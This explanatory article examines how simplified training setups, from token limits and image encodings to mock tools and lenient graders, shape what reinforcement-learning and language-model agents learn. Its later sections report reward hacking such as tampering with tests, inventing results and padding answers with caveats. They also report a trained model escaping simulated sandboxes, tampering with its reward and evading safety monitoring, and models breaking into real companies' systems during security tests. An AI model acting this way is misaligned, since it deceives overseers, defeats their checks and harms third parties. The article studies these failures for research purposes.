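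If an episode that is cut short scores zero, training can favor a worse method that finishes on time. Suppose careful reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time when allowed to finish, but exceeds the limit in half of all cases. It scores 0.45 on average. A quicker method that always finishes and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, so training favors it even though the careful method would be better without the limit.

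Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this effect deliberately in *ThinkPrune* to make models reason more briefly. A response received a reward of 1 if it gave a correct answer within the token limit and 0 otherwise. The researchers also stated the limit in the instructions during training. In one version, they lowered it in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They then tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

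| Model | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 | 3,574 | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 | 3,370 | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 | 4,494 | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The models still gave much shorter responses after the limit was gone, as the researchers wanted. But they had not learned to stop at 2,000 tokens. The first model used an average of 5,631 tokens on difficult problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the training did not harm the models' ability to reason at length when necessary.

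Training with a token limit seems to have done QwQ-32B some harm. Its accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on the AIME problems but only 1.3 on MATH-500, an easier set. The researchers deliberately accepted part of this loss in exchange for shorter responses. From each stage of training, they chose the version with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on a separate set of problems had fallen by no more than a tenth. Even so, a token limit can leave a model with a habit of brevity that reduces accuracy most on problems where long reasoning is most useful.

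Models that work on long tasks can show a different kind of hurry. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes "context anxiety" in some models, which start wrapping up their work too early as they near what they treat as their context limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* names Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, as one that did this. The company's engineers responded by clearing the context partway through a task and letting the work continue from there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes how they combined these resets with structured notes that pass the state of the work to the next agent.

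This behavior resembles the hopping robot's photo finish. If work really has to stop when the context is full, it makes sense for a model to wrap up beforehand. But if the surrounding software can clear the context and carry on, a full context doesn't end the task, and a model that wraps up early gives up work it could have completed.

The resemblance doesn't establish a common cause. Giving zero reward to responses cut off at a token limit could plausibly teach a model to hurry when it is running out of room, but these reports describe the behavior and ways to work around it without showing that such training caused it. Models also tend to lose track of a long task as the context fills up, so they might be stopping early in response to that. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, changing only how they score unfinished responses, and comparing what each copy does as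 its context runs out.

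## What happens when the agent sees too little or too much?

Time limits affect which situations an agent reaches, and its observations affect which of those situations it can tell apart. An agent without a memory has to respond in the same way to two situations that look identical to it. Developers can change what an agent observes in at least three ways. They can hide information, such as the part of a map outside a camera's view. They can supply information during training that the agent will later lack, such as the exact position of every object in a simulator. Or they can re-encode the scene, which keeps most of the information but makes some features easier to use than others.

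### A preference for color that depended on the encoding

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line. When the agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they usually chose the gem, so they seemed to care more about color than shape. To investigate why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

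The original comparison was uneven because in many tests the agent could not have seen the red line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, where both objects stayed visible and had pure colors. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested them all on the same 1,000 levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent took about 96, so the researchers could distinguish a change of preference from a loss of skill. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident in about a fifth of episodes, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full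 preference.

Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred it to the gem. Neither a simple preference for yellow nor one for lines can explain both results.

The explanation they propose is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either red or green, and training rewards both methods equally. On a black background, the objects look like this:

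| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | A line | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer color. If the choice is between the gem and a green line, the line looks exactly like its training target, and the same agent appears to prefer shape.

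To test this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines also helped predict whether it would prefer the yellow gem to the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents.

The explanation is incomplete. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could only have used the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical to a red one. Yet about half of them chose a red gem over a yellow line, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. One agent from the yellow-line experiment preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about both color and shape.

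Most of these agents stayed competent, so if the designer wanted them to seek lines, those that went to the gem were pursuing the wrong goal. But the evidence doesn't show that such an agent "values yellow". Many of them seem to have headed for whatever resembled the target in the channel they relied on, and that channel could change with the random seed. A developer who tested one agent with one pair of objects could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers attribute only part of the behavior to the encoding and caution that their small mazes may have been too uniform for agents to learn more general ideas of color and shape.

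### AlphaStar with and without a camera

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy the opponent's base. Human players see only part of the map in detail and have to move a camera to see the rest. In December 2018, AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa, without needing a camera. It received the properties of its own units and of every enemy unit they could see, anywhere on the map.

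DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a later version that had to decide where to point the camera and could only perceive and act on what was on the screen. DeepMind then trained two new agents, one with this camera interface and one with the original. Both began by imitating human games and continued with reinforcement learning against the same league of opponents. The camera agent became "almost as strong" as the other, with a rating above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal scale. But in an exhibition game, MaNa beat a prototype camera agent that had trained for only seven days.

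That loss can't be attributed to the camera. It was a single game against a prototype, while the league that produced the December agents had run for 14 days. MaNa had also played five games against earlier versions of AlphaStar. A fairer test would have matched him against an agent with the original interface and as much training as the prototype, but DeepMind reports no such game. The game also doesn't show what happens when an agent loses information it has learned to rely on, because the new agent had trained with the camera from the start.

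There is better evidence that the camera made the game harder. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared agents that had only imitated human games. Against the strongest built-in opponent they used, these agents won 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it. More training largely made up for this. After 44 days of training, a later AlphaStar with a camera and tighter speed limits earned ratings between 5,835 and 6,275 on the public game server, depending on which of the game's three races it played, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked human players. These ratings aren't comparable with the internal figure of 7,000. Any harm from the camera was to the agent's skill, and neither account suggests that it changed what the agent was trying to do.

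AlphaStar also received some information during training that it would not have in real games. The part of the system that estimated value received the opponent's observations, which raised the win rate in one experiment from 22% to 82%. The part that chose actions never received them, and the value estimates weren't needed during play, so when training ended, AlphaStar lost none of the inputs it used to choose its actions.

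### A brake light that predicts braking

Extra information can also cause harm when it is still available after training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from recorded images. One model's images show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other's have the dashboard covered. Both models predict the recorded actions well, but on the road the first brakes only when the light is already on, because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as its cause. The second has learned to brake for pedestrians.

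A model that makes this mistake can still predict the recorded driver's actions accurately. Suppose the driver brakes for 10 consecutive steps out of every 100. Her action differs from her previous one only twice, when she starts braking and when she stops, so the rule "repeat the previous action" predicts 98% of her actions correctly. But a car that starts without braking and follows this rule will never brake, because the model now controls the light that the human driver controlled in the recordings.

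De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some imitators the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Other imitators had identical networks and learned from the same demonstrations, but without the previous action. All predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on examples held back from training. But when they acted for themselves, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others did but scored lower.

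The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving simulation. A model that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 versus 269). It also had about twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), although these numbers varied widely.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which observations actually caused the expert's actions. In one of their control tasks, the agent observes 14 numbers, each of which may or may not be a cause, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible combinations. They trained a single network to imitate the expert using any combination, by blanking out random inputs and including a record of which ones were missing. They then ran the network with different combinations and used the total reward to estimate how much each input helped. In both control tasks, a few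 tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. An alternative is to ask the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differ most between combinations.

This remedy requires either a reward or an expert to consult, and it works best if each input represents one thing. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one task so that each mixed several quantities, the score after consulting the expert fell from −140 to −165. For the Atari games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. Consulting the expert did not work in these games.

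This kind of causal confusion is best described as a habit. The car can brake, and nothing suggests that it is aiming for a different destination, but it keeps doing what it was already doing. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes such failures as a continuing risk of imitation learning. Its examples include cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually stayed stopped, and robots that base their movements on the camera's viewpoint and ignore instructions. Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. Some attribute them to the model's own actions leading it into situations that the recordings didn't cover, rather than to causal confusion.

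### Teachers who see more than their students

Learning directly from camera images is slow, so robot developers often train in two stages. They first train a teacher model in simulation with exact information about its surroundings, then train a student model to imitate the teacher using only what a real robot would see. The student may then learn from behavior that only makes sense with information it lacks.

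Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured this in simple simulated tasks. In three of them, the teachers had a success rate of 1.00, but students that imitated recordings of those teachers did badly:

| Task | What only the teacher knew | Student imitating the teacher | Student learning from reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the correct corner of a grid | Which of the four corners was correct | 0.24 | 1.00 |
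| Cross a grid of obstacles | What was beside and behind it | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Collect boxes in a room | Where all the boxes were | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The corner task shows why more imitation wouldn't help. The teacher always heads straight for the correct corner, but to the student every episode begins in the same way. The best it can do as an imitator is to choose each corner a quarter of the time. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, give a general formula for this limit:

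$$\mathbb{E}\,D(T \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}\,D(T \,\|\, \bar{T}) + \mathbb{E}\,D(\bar{T} \,\|\, p)$$

Here T is the teacher's set of action probabilities, p is the student's, and $\bar{T}$ is the teacher's average over all the situations that look alike to the student. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training can reduce the last term to zero, but it can't change the term before it, which is log 4, or about 1.39, at the start of the corner task.

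A student could succeed by visiting the corners one after another, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it never has to search. For the same reason, the teacher in the obstacle task never turns to look around, although its student can see only the three cells in front of it. Adding a reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the obstacle task, one method that combined the reward with pressure to agree with the teacher had a success rate of 0.00, compared with 1.00 for learning from the reward alone.

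When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same observations as the teachers, imitation succeeded every time in all three tasks. This is good evidence that the missing information caused the failure. The students had not learned the skill of searching, and there is no sign that they were pursuing a different goal.

The researchers addressed this by restricting the teacher. They converted both agents' observations into a shared representation that keeps only what both can see, and trained the teacher to act on that. The students then had success rates of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98. To check whether the teacher's representation still contained information that only the teacher could see, the researchers trained another network to predict the correct corner from it. The network was right 25.4% of the time, about as often as guessing. When the researchers also let the reward influence the representation,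 the teacher remained just as successful in the corner task, but its student's success rate fell to 0.28.

A teacher that sees more than its student can still be useful if the student can infer most of the missing information. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied simulated walking robots that had to infer their state from recent images. As the researchers added more random noise to the robots' motors, imitating a better-informed teacher became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning. A teacher trained with extra noise could also be better to imitate than one trained in the student's own environment. This may be because its actions changed more gradually between states, so a student that slightly misjudged the state would still act sensibly.

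### Learning from a model that has seen the answer

Developers now train language models in a similar way. In self-distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, receives extra material such as a worked solution, and another copy, the student, learns to match the teacher's responses without it. The teacher's advantage can be large. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher with the reference answer rescued 77% of failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student.

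Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that a teacher that can see the solution sounds much more certain. On 100 fairly hard mathematics problems, a model working alone used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per response, compared with about 9 times when it could see the full solution. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct responses, written either without help or with the solution in view. The model's score on AIME problems from 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the first kind, and to 20.2% after training on the second.

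Every response in both sets was correct, so checking the answers would not have revealed the problem. The model had learned to reason as if it already had the solution and lost the habit of doubting and correcting itself. To test whether this habit mattered, Kim and colleagues penalized the same words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Responses became shorter and less accurate, though the drop in accuracy was smaller. An earlier paper by much the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), found that training on responses without expressions of doubt lowered AIME scores in all five models tested.

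Losing this habit doesn't always hurt. Self-distillation improved results on a set of chemistry questions with only six main types of problem, where a model has less need to reconsider its approach. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that the risk depends on the kind of information the teacher receives. The more that information presupposes the solution, the more likely the student is to memorize it instead of learning from it.

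Training can make models that answer questions about images less likely to examine those images closely. Dai and colleagues examined four published methods in which the teacher model sees an enlarged crop of the relevant detail and the student model sees the whole picture. In the training examples, that detail typically took up 68% of the teacher's visual input but only 1.1% of the student's. The resulting students agreed with false statements about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but the students used it on 7% to 59% of them.

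When the researchers forced these students to zoom, they still found the right part of the image, so they had kept the skill but no longer tended to use it. This change was easy to miss because one of the methods had also raised average accuracy on six standard tests, to 76.8% compared with 71.7% for reinforcement learning on the same data. Dai and colleagues instead rewarded the student for zooming in on the region that the teacher had been shown, and taught it when zooming was worthwhile. Their student zoomed on 87% of questions and scored about 5.5 points higher on the same six tests than the earlier method that had reached 76.8%.

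## How do simplified environments shape language-model agents?

Language models also learn to do jobs that take many steps and several software tools, such as rebooking a flight or repairing a program. Developers seldom let an unfinished agent practice on live systems and paying customers. They use constructed environments instead, for much the same reasons that they train robots in simulation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also mentions data privacy as a reason. These environments have more separate parts than a maze does, and each part can leave something out.

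### What a practice environment contains

An agent might be trained to handle requests from an airline's customers. Each episode starts with a task prompt containing the airline's rules, the available tools and the customer's first message. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps its mistakes from affecting other systems. When it calls a tool, the reply may come from working software or from a mock, a stand-in that only produces plausible output. Another language model may play the customer. At the end, an automatic grader assigns the reward. The grader may be a program that compares the agent's tool calls with a correct answer, or a language model that reads the whole exchange.

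| Part | Common simplification | What the agent may never practice |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | A complete, solvable request | Working out what it may and may not do |
| Sandbox | No other people's systems within reach | Actions with lasting effects on others |
| Tools | Immediate, correct replies | Timeouts, refusals and partial data |
| Simulated user | A patient customer with a fixed aim | People who are mistaken or change their minds |
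| Grader | A single score for the result | Avoiding costs and side effects that the score omits |

Developers can put back some of what simplified environments leave out. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called TRUSTEE, in which a small language model, Qwen3-8B, writes the tasks, plays the user, makes up the tools' replies and grades the result. The simulated user can be an expert, a beginner or a novice, and its requests can be clear or ambiguous. Training starts with easy settings and moves to harder ones as the agent's average reward rises. On a test of longer exchanges, the agent scored 39.88% before this training, 46.38% after the gradual version, and 32.75% when it was given the most difficult users from the beginning. In this case, leaving out the difficult users at first clearly helped.

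Another choice in the same environment could teach an unwanted habit. TRUSTEE's tasks require one to three tool calls, and an agent that calls no tools gets a negative reward, a rule the researchers added to keep training stable. "Call a tool when the task requires one" and "always call a tool" therefore earn the same reward, like "go right" and "go to the coin" at the fork. The difference would show only when somebody asked a question that the agent could answer without a tool.

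### Inventing the tools' replies

Building a working copy of an airline's booking system takes a lot of engineering, and the copy is no use for training an agent to work in an office or a shop. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this work with Simia, a method in which a language model simulates the software. The simulating model receives a description of the tools, the rules, the expected format of replies, one example of a completed task and the conversation so far. In one case, the agent asked for a customer's details. The example contained no such record, so the simulating model took what it could from the reservation and made up the rest, including a street address and a date of birth.

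Li and colleagues used the method in two ways. They had language models write complete practice conversations, about 90,000 of them for airline and retail tasks from roughly 5,000 originals, and trained other models to imitate these conversations. They then continued with reinforcement learning in which o4-mini, an OpenAI model, both supplied the tools' replies and decided at the end whether the agent had succeeded. The agent received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

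The skills carried over to working tools. In τ²-bench, a test where the tools are ordinary software and a language model plays the customer, Qwen3-8B's average success on airline and retail tasks rose from 23.8% to 49.3% after the imitation stage and to 51.0% after reinforcement learning. But the original conversations came from the same kinds of tasks as the test, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar jobs.

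Tang and colleagues ran a wider set of tests when they compared Simia's reinforcement learning with their own method. Both started from Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Before training (%) | After Simia's reinforcement learning (%) | After TRUSTEE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 24.00 | 38.00 | 26.00 |
| Retail customer service | 42.98 | 35.09 | 45.61 |
| Telecom customer service | 15.79 | 3.51 | 17.54 |
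| General tool calls, single exchange | 87.77 | 32.40 | 89.65 |
| General tool calls, several exchanges | 39.88 | 2.00 | 46.38 |

If these figures are right, the agent got better at airline tasks after training in a narrow simulated world but lost much of its general skill with tools. The figures call for caution because Tang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. Format may also explain some of the collapse, since several other agents in their experiments scored almost nothing when they had to call tools in the benchmark's standard way but did far better when prompted differently. TRUSTEE's results, from tasks that drew on tools in 49 categories, show that invented replies don't have to narrow an agent's skills.

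Tang and colleagues also argue that a simulator doesn't need to be accurate. If an agent looks up the weather in Seattle, it matters little whether the reply gives the actual temperature, because the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, supply the right city and date, and give an answer consistent with the reply. This is persuasive for tools that only look something up, but many tools also change something, and a simulator for those has to keep track of what the agent has done.

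### How often the simulated world is wrong

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as simulators on 400 tool calls from 167 environments written in code. Each model received the environment's stored data, the tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The researchers compared these predictions with the results of running the code.

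The models were right 99% to 100% of the time when the data should have stayed the same, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something should have changed. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% on calls that made a single change, and no model did better than 4% on calls that made five. A quarter of the calls made no changes, so a simulator that always predicted no change would have scored 25% overall, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven models.

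The models predicted replies much more accurately than the data behind them. GLM-5 predicted the exact reply for 81.5% of the calls that made three to six changes, but the correct data for only 14.0%. Among calls with at least three changes, four of the models gave a perfect reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong, so an agent that saw only the reply would have no sign of the error.

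When an agent cancels a ticket, a real system would mark the ticket as canceled, free the seat and start a refund. A simulator might confirm the cancellation but fail to track the refund. If the agent then checks on the refund, a simulator that works from the conversation may give an answer that matches its earlier confirmation. Checking would take extra steps and earn no reward, and TRUSTEE's strictest grading penalizes redundant attempts and inefficiency. Training of this kind could discourage agents from checking their work, which is a valuable habit with real systems. This is only a hypothesis, because *EnvSimBench* measured the simulators and not the agents trained in them.

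The test was strict in that a single wrong entry counted as a failure, even if it was a time stamp that nobody could predict without running the code. The main results also come from models that answered without first reasoning step by step, whereas Simia relies on reasoning models. In other ways the test was lenient. Each model received the exact starting data and the tool's code, which Simia's simulator does without, and an error in one prediction could not carry over into the next. Special training helped a little. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 45.3% overall, but it also scored close to zero on calls with five or more changes.

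Developers can avoid these errors by running environments as code, but training can take longer. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, a method that builds coded environments took 170 hours to train Qwen3-8B, while TRUSTEE took 30. Code that works correctly may also fail to resemble the real environment. The survey by Li, Jin and colleagues concludes that researchers have good ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done too little work on measuring how closely it matches the real world.

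### Faulty tools and unfamiliar languages

Real tools fail in ways that practice tools often don't. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 clean tasks in 22 ways, based mostly on faults that developers had reported in widely used agent software, and tested 21 models on them. Typos and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading names and descriptions of tools reduced it by about 40%, and an error message in response to the agent's first tool call reduced it by about 30%. Larger models didn't reliably do better.

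The researchers also trained agents, which makes this one of the few direct tests of what a simplification does to a language model. They started with a published model that had learned to use tools from about 4,000 clean examples. They then trained a second copy of the same base model with the same code and settings, but on altered examples that contained typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. Neither agent saw a tool return an error during training. Both scored about 64% on clean tasks, but the agent trained on the altered examples closed about 27% of the performance gap caused by tool errors. Zhou and colleagues think it had learned to retry more persistently.

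This test especially favors persistence. An agent got full credit if it tried the correct tool again after an error and no credit if it gave up. Retrying is sensible after a timeout, but one of the six errors was a refusal of access, and an agent that is denied access by a real system should sometimes stop and ask. A test designed to be more realistic than the training can therefore have its own simplifications, and developers who train against it may strengthen a tendency they don't want.

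In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) also found that agents that score well under clean conditions can be fragile. Across 15,456 test cases with seven models, disturbances in the tools' output did the most damage. This broadly fits Zhou and colleagues' finding about error messages, although misleading descriptions did even more harm in Zhou's tests.

Practice in one language can leave a similar gap. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026) tested how well models call tools when users write in different languages. Liu and colleagues reproduce the error rates for five models and, in their four-part scheme, classify the problem as a gap in what the agent observes. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of cases in English and 28.5% in Chinese. Qwen3-Next-80B's error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

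The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) calls this "argument language mismatch" and notes that standard scoring hides the cause by grouping it with other mistakes. Results for Igbo, a Nigerian language, support this explanation. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, and GPT-5's rate was 20.0%. The models have presumably seen far more Chinese than Igbo, so a poor grasp of the language can't be the main reason for the errors.

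This seems to be a loss of skill rather than a change of goal, since the agent still tries to do what the user asked but the software rejects the call. Training mostly on English examples may be the cause, but that is an inference, because the study compares languages rather than agents with different training. The problem may also be shrinking. In *BabelArena* (2026), which covers newer models such as GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, errors explicitly related to language account for only 3% to 5% of failures. For agents working in Thai and Tamil, a larger share of failures comes from misusing tools and getting stuck in loops.

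### Missing parts and broken parts

An environment can also be defective, either because its grader is easy to fool or because nobody can complete the task honestly. One way to tell a defect from a simplification is to check whether any other behavior earns more than the one the designer intended. In CoinRun, an agent that went to the coin would have earned the full reward, so by this test the environment was simplified rather than defective.

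Suppose an agent can solve a programming task honestly 60% of the time, and can always pass by tampering with the tests. If passing earns a reward of 1, tampering earns 0.4 more per episode on average, so training pushes the agent toward it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice in a small environment where a model can solve an arithmetic puzzle or manipulate the program that checks its answer. The researchers can measure both, so they can separate real success from reward hacking.

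Simplifying an environment can unintentionally reward an agent for making things up. For example, a developer might replace a customer database with a mock and forget to include the customer that the task is about. The agent then can't finish the job honestly. If the grader will accept a convincing report, an agent that invents a result scores higher than one that admits it found nothing.

Automatic graders are simplifications too, because they stand in for people who would judge the work. Tang and colleagues checked TRUSTEE's grader on 410 attempts whose correctness they mostly knew in advance. It approved 93% of the correct attempts, but 28% of the attempts it approved were wrong. Rule-based graders can also make mistakes. The researchers reviewed by hand 20 attempts that their rule-based grader had rejected and found that 10 were correct. Seven of these had failed because the rules required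 too exact a match, and three because the official answer was malformed.

### Notes to an absent reviewer

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that training environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to bad behavior in its commercial models. It published the report on August 31, a month after disclosing that Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests.

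In February 2026, Anthropic staff training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning noticed that the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some of its training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a version of the model from before it had learned these behaviors, and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again.

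The notes could have spread if training didn't penalize them in tasks without a reviewer. Suppose a note adds 0.1 to the reward in the 5% of tasks where the prompt mentions a reviewer, and makes no difference elsewhere. A model that writes notes on every task gains an average of 0.005 per task, the same as a model that writes them only when there is a reviewer, so the reward doesn't favor either model. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic also describes the behavior as an undesirable generalization from the environments with a reviewer.

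The model may have learned a simple habit of adding notes to its work, or it may have been trying to please whoever was grading it. OpenAI's alignment blog calls the second possibility "reward-seeking", where a model forms some representation of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Developers could test for reward-seeking by telling the model that nobody will read its comments, or that the grader penalizes them. A model acting from habit would probably keep adding notes, while a reward-seeking model should stop. There is no mention of such a test in Anthropic's account. The caveats are just as ambiguous, since a model could add them by rote or because it expected them to score well.

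Anthropic had been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the problem only late in training. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. It also discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning in some training runs, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

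That figure is a count of environments with problems, many of which may have taught the model nothing harmful. A broken task that always scores zero mostly wastes computing power. The count could also be too low, because Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and that other flawed environments had gone undetected.

### Training on 80 flawed environments

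To find out what such environments can do to a model, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 real training environments of this kind. The model was comparable in size to Claude Opus, one of the company's larger lines. In each environment, either a model had already hacked the reward during a training run, or a quality review had found that a model could.

Anthropic then placed the trained model in simulated situations, some of them modeled on the 2026 security incidents, in which another language model made up the result of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, including some belonging to third parties. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give dangerous advice when a grader would approve of it, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The announcement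 describes these behaviors without giving rates, and refers readers to a longer post on the company's Alignment Science blog.

For comparison, Anthropic ran the security simulations on the same model before the extra training and on several of its publicly available models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the public models differ from the trained model in many other ways.

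When GPT-5 made errors in Chinese, it was trying to do the right thing and got a detail wrong. By contrast, the model in this experiment carried out long sequences of competent actions, and Anthropic describes it as strongly motivated to achieve high scores and willing to do harm along the way. That fits the definition of goal misgeneralization better than a loss of skill does, except that the reward itself taught the model to cheat in the defective environments, where cheating earned more. The model generalized from that cheating to a willingness to do much worse things for the same end.

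The experiment doesn't show how much of the change the flaws caused, because any further reinforcement learning might make a model more determined to finish its tasks. Giving a copy of the model the same amount of training on 80 sound environments would have been a useful control, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention one. The model also trained only on flawed environments in this stage, whereas they were a minority in Anthropic's regular training.

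The simulated tests also have limits. *EnvSimBench* found that language models can give convincing replies while losing track of the state of the world, so an attack that succeeded in the simulation might have failed on a real computer. The trained model may also have treated the scenarios as fiction. All the models faced the same security simulations, so these weaknesses don't explain the difference between them unless some were better at recognizing a test. But a test without real systems can't establish Anthropic's conclusion that reward hacking in training can make models willing to take harmful actions in the real world.

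Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which supports its view that its spring clean-up kept its other models from behaving as badly. In September, it offered the hypothesis that updated training environments had improved its models. The experiment also concerns defects. Some of the 80 environments may have been hackable because a developer left something out, but Anthropic doesn't separate those from the rest, so the results don't measure the effect of simplification alone.

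Researchers outside Anthropic have also looked for a spread from small cheats to serious misbehavior. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom for the UK AI Security Institute, followed up an earlier Anthropic study and, as its title indicates, found the effect in part. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless reward hacking went on to hack rewards even when this required serious harm and evading oversight. Five ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, did this in fewer than 10% of such tasks, although they may have suspected a test. Because that study trained models to imitate written examples, it shows that the behavior can spread once a model has learned it, but not how readily a model learns it by trial and error in a flawed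 environment.

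## What happened when a supposed simulation was real?

In Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments, every system the model attacked was simulated. Between July and September 2026, the company also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during security tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. The incidents show how the models acted under that false assumption, but because they happened in testing rather than training, they don't show where the models learned to act that way.

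### Four exercises with a live connection

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests. The models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. None of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise.

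The July disclosure covered three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added the fourth and examined the first three in detail.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it took the outside systems to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plan that involved a public software repository | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
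| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down automatically | A replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company | It stopped by itself |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | A real company taking part in the exercise | It lost access in the run studied most closely |
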